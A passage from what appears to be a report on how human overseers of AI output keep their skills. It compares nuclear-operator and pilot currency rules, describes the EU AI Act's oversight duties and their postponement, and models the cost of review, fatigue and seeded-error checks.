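| Return after a lapse | 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant | Three supervised takeoffs and landings, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure |
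| Tests | Annual operating test, plus written examinations | A check pilot certifies proficiency after a lapse, and other training and checking rules apply |

The reactor minimum is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time quarter. Neither minimum specifies how much people must do without automation, so an operator could meet the reactor minimum on shifts when nothing goes wrong. The nuclear rules partly make up for this by requiring operators to practise responding to certain faults every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, on a simulator if necessary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) that it is revising these rules.

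The US minimum for landings does little to protect pilots' manual flying skills. The long-haul captains in the simulator study described earlier landed about three times as often as it requires, and a quarter of them still flew too imprecisely to pass a licence test. Pilots can also treat the rule as a formality. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes renewing landing currency in a simulator as "a routine chore" for relief pilots on international flights.

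Regulators can also recommend practice without finding out whether it happens. Gan and Gan report that the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged more manual flying in 2013. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

Gan and Gan suggest adapting the nuclear approach for reviewers, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set the minimum by the detection rate the organisation needs, not by hours. The organisation would first have to measure how fast its reviewers forget.

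### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act regulates people who oversee high-risk AI, which includes some systems used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, but probably not an ordinary coding assistant. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

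For systems that identify people biometrically, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Two people who both see the AI's proposed match may still make the same mistake.

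These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the National Law Review reports that it postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Gan and Gan note that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should keep their competence when AI does the routine work. Neither article sets a minimum amount of practice or requires regular unaided tests, though "necessary competence" could be read to mean competence throughout a person's time in the job. A company could appoint well-trained overseers and have no measurement of their skill three years later.

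### Costs and token checking

Programmers needed 10.8 minutes per task to fix seeded faults. At that rate, carefully checking 20% of 1,000 monthly outputs takes 36 hours, and checking 30% takes 54. If the company adds this work without giving reviewers more time, they may tire and miss more errors, so the extra checking could lower *s* while it raises *h*.

The nuclear industry has separate rules to limit fatigue. A notice in the Federal Register (2011) describes rules that required a minimum average number of days off per week. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked to replace them with an average limit of 54 working hours a week. A company that sets a minimum for checking also needs to limit how much each reviewer checks in a day.

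Tired or bored reviewers may also meet the minimum by approving items without checking them. In the worked example with *k* at 100 and *v*₀ at 0.02, if reviewers do this for half of the items required by a 20% minimum, the real checking share is 10%. The error rate is then 15% instead of 6%, though the company's records still show a checking share of 20%. Seeding errors among the required items would reveal the problem. It would also give reviewers more faults to practise on, since 200 randomly chosen outputs from an AI with a 1% error rate contain only about two.

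Some checking isn't worth the time it takes. With *k* at 100 and tests that catch 10% of the errors reviewers miss, a 20% minimum lowers true error only from 2.7% to 2.1%. If the tests catch just 1%, the same minimum lowers it from 15% to 5%. A company with good tests could reasonably spend the 36 hours improving them instead, unless the most harmful errors are ones the tests can't detect.

Reviewers can also make the result worse. Heydari cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did much better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If an AI already outperforms its reviewers, some of their changes may introduce errors. A company can check by auditing a random sample of the outputs that reviewers changed and comparing each with the AI's original. If the changes do more harm than good, the reviewers could practise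 on old cases until they improve and leave live outputs alone in the meantime.
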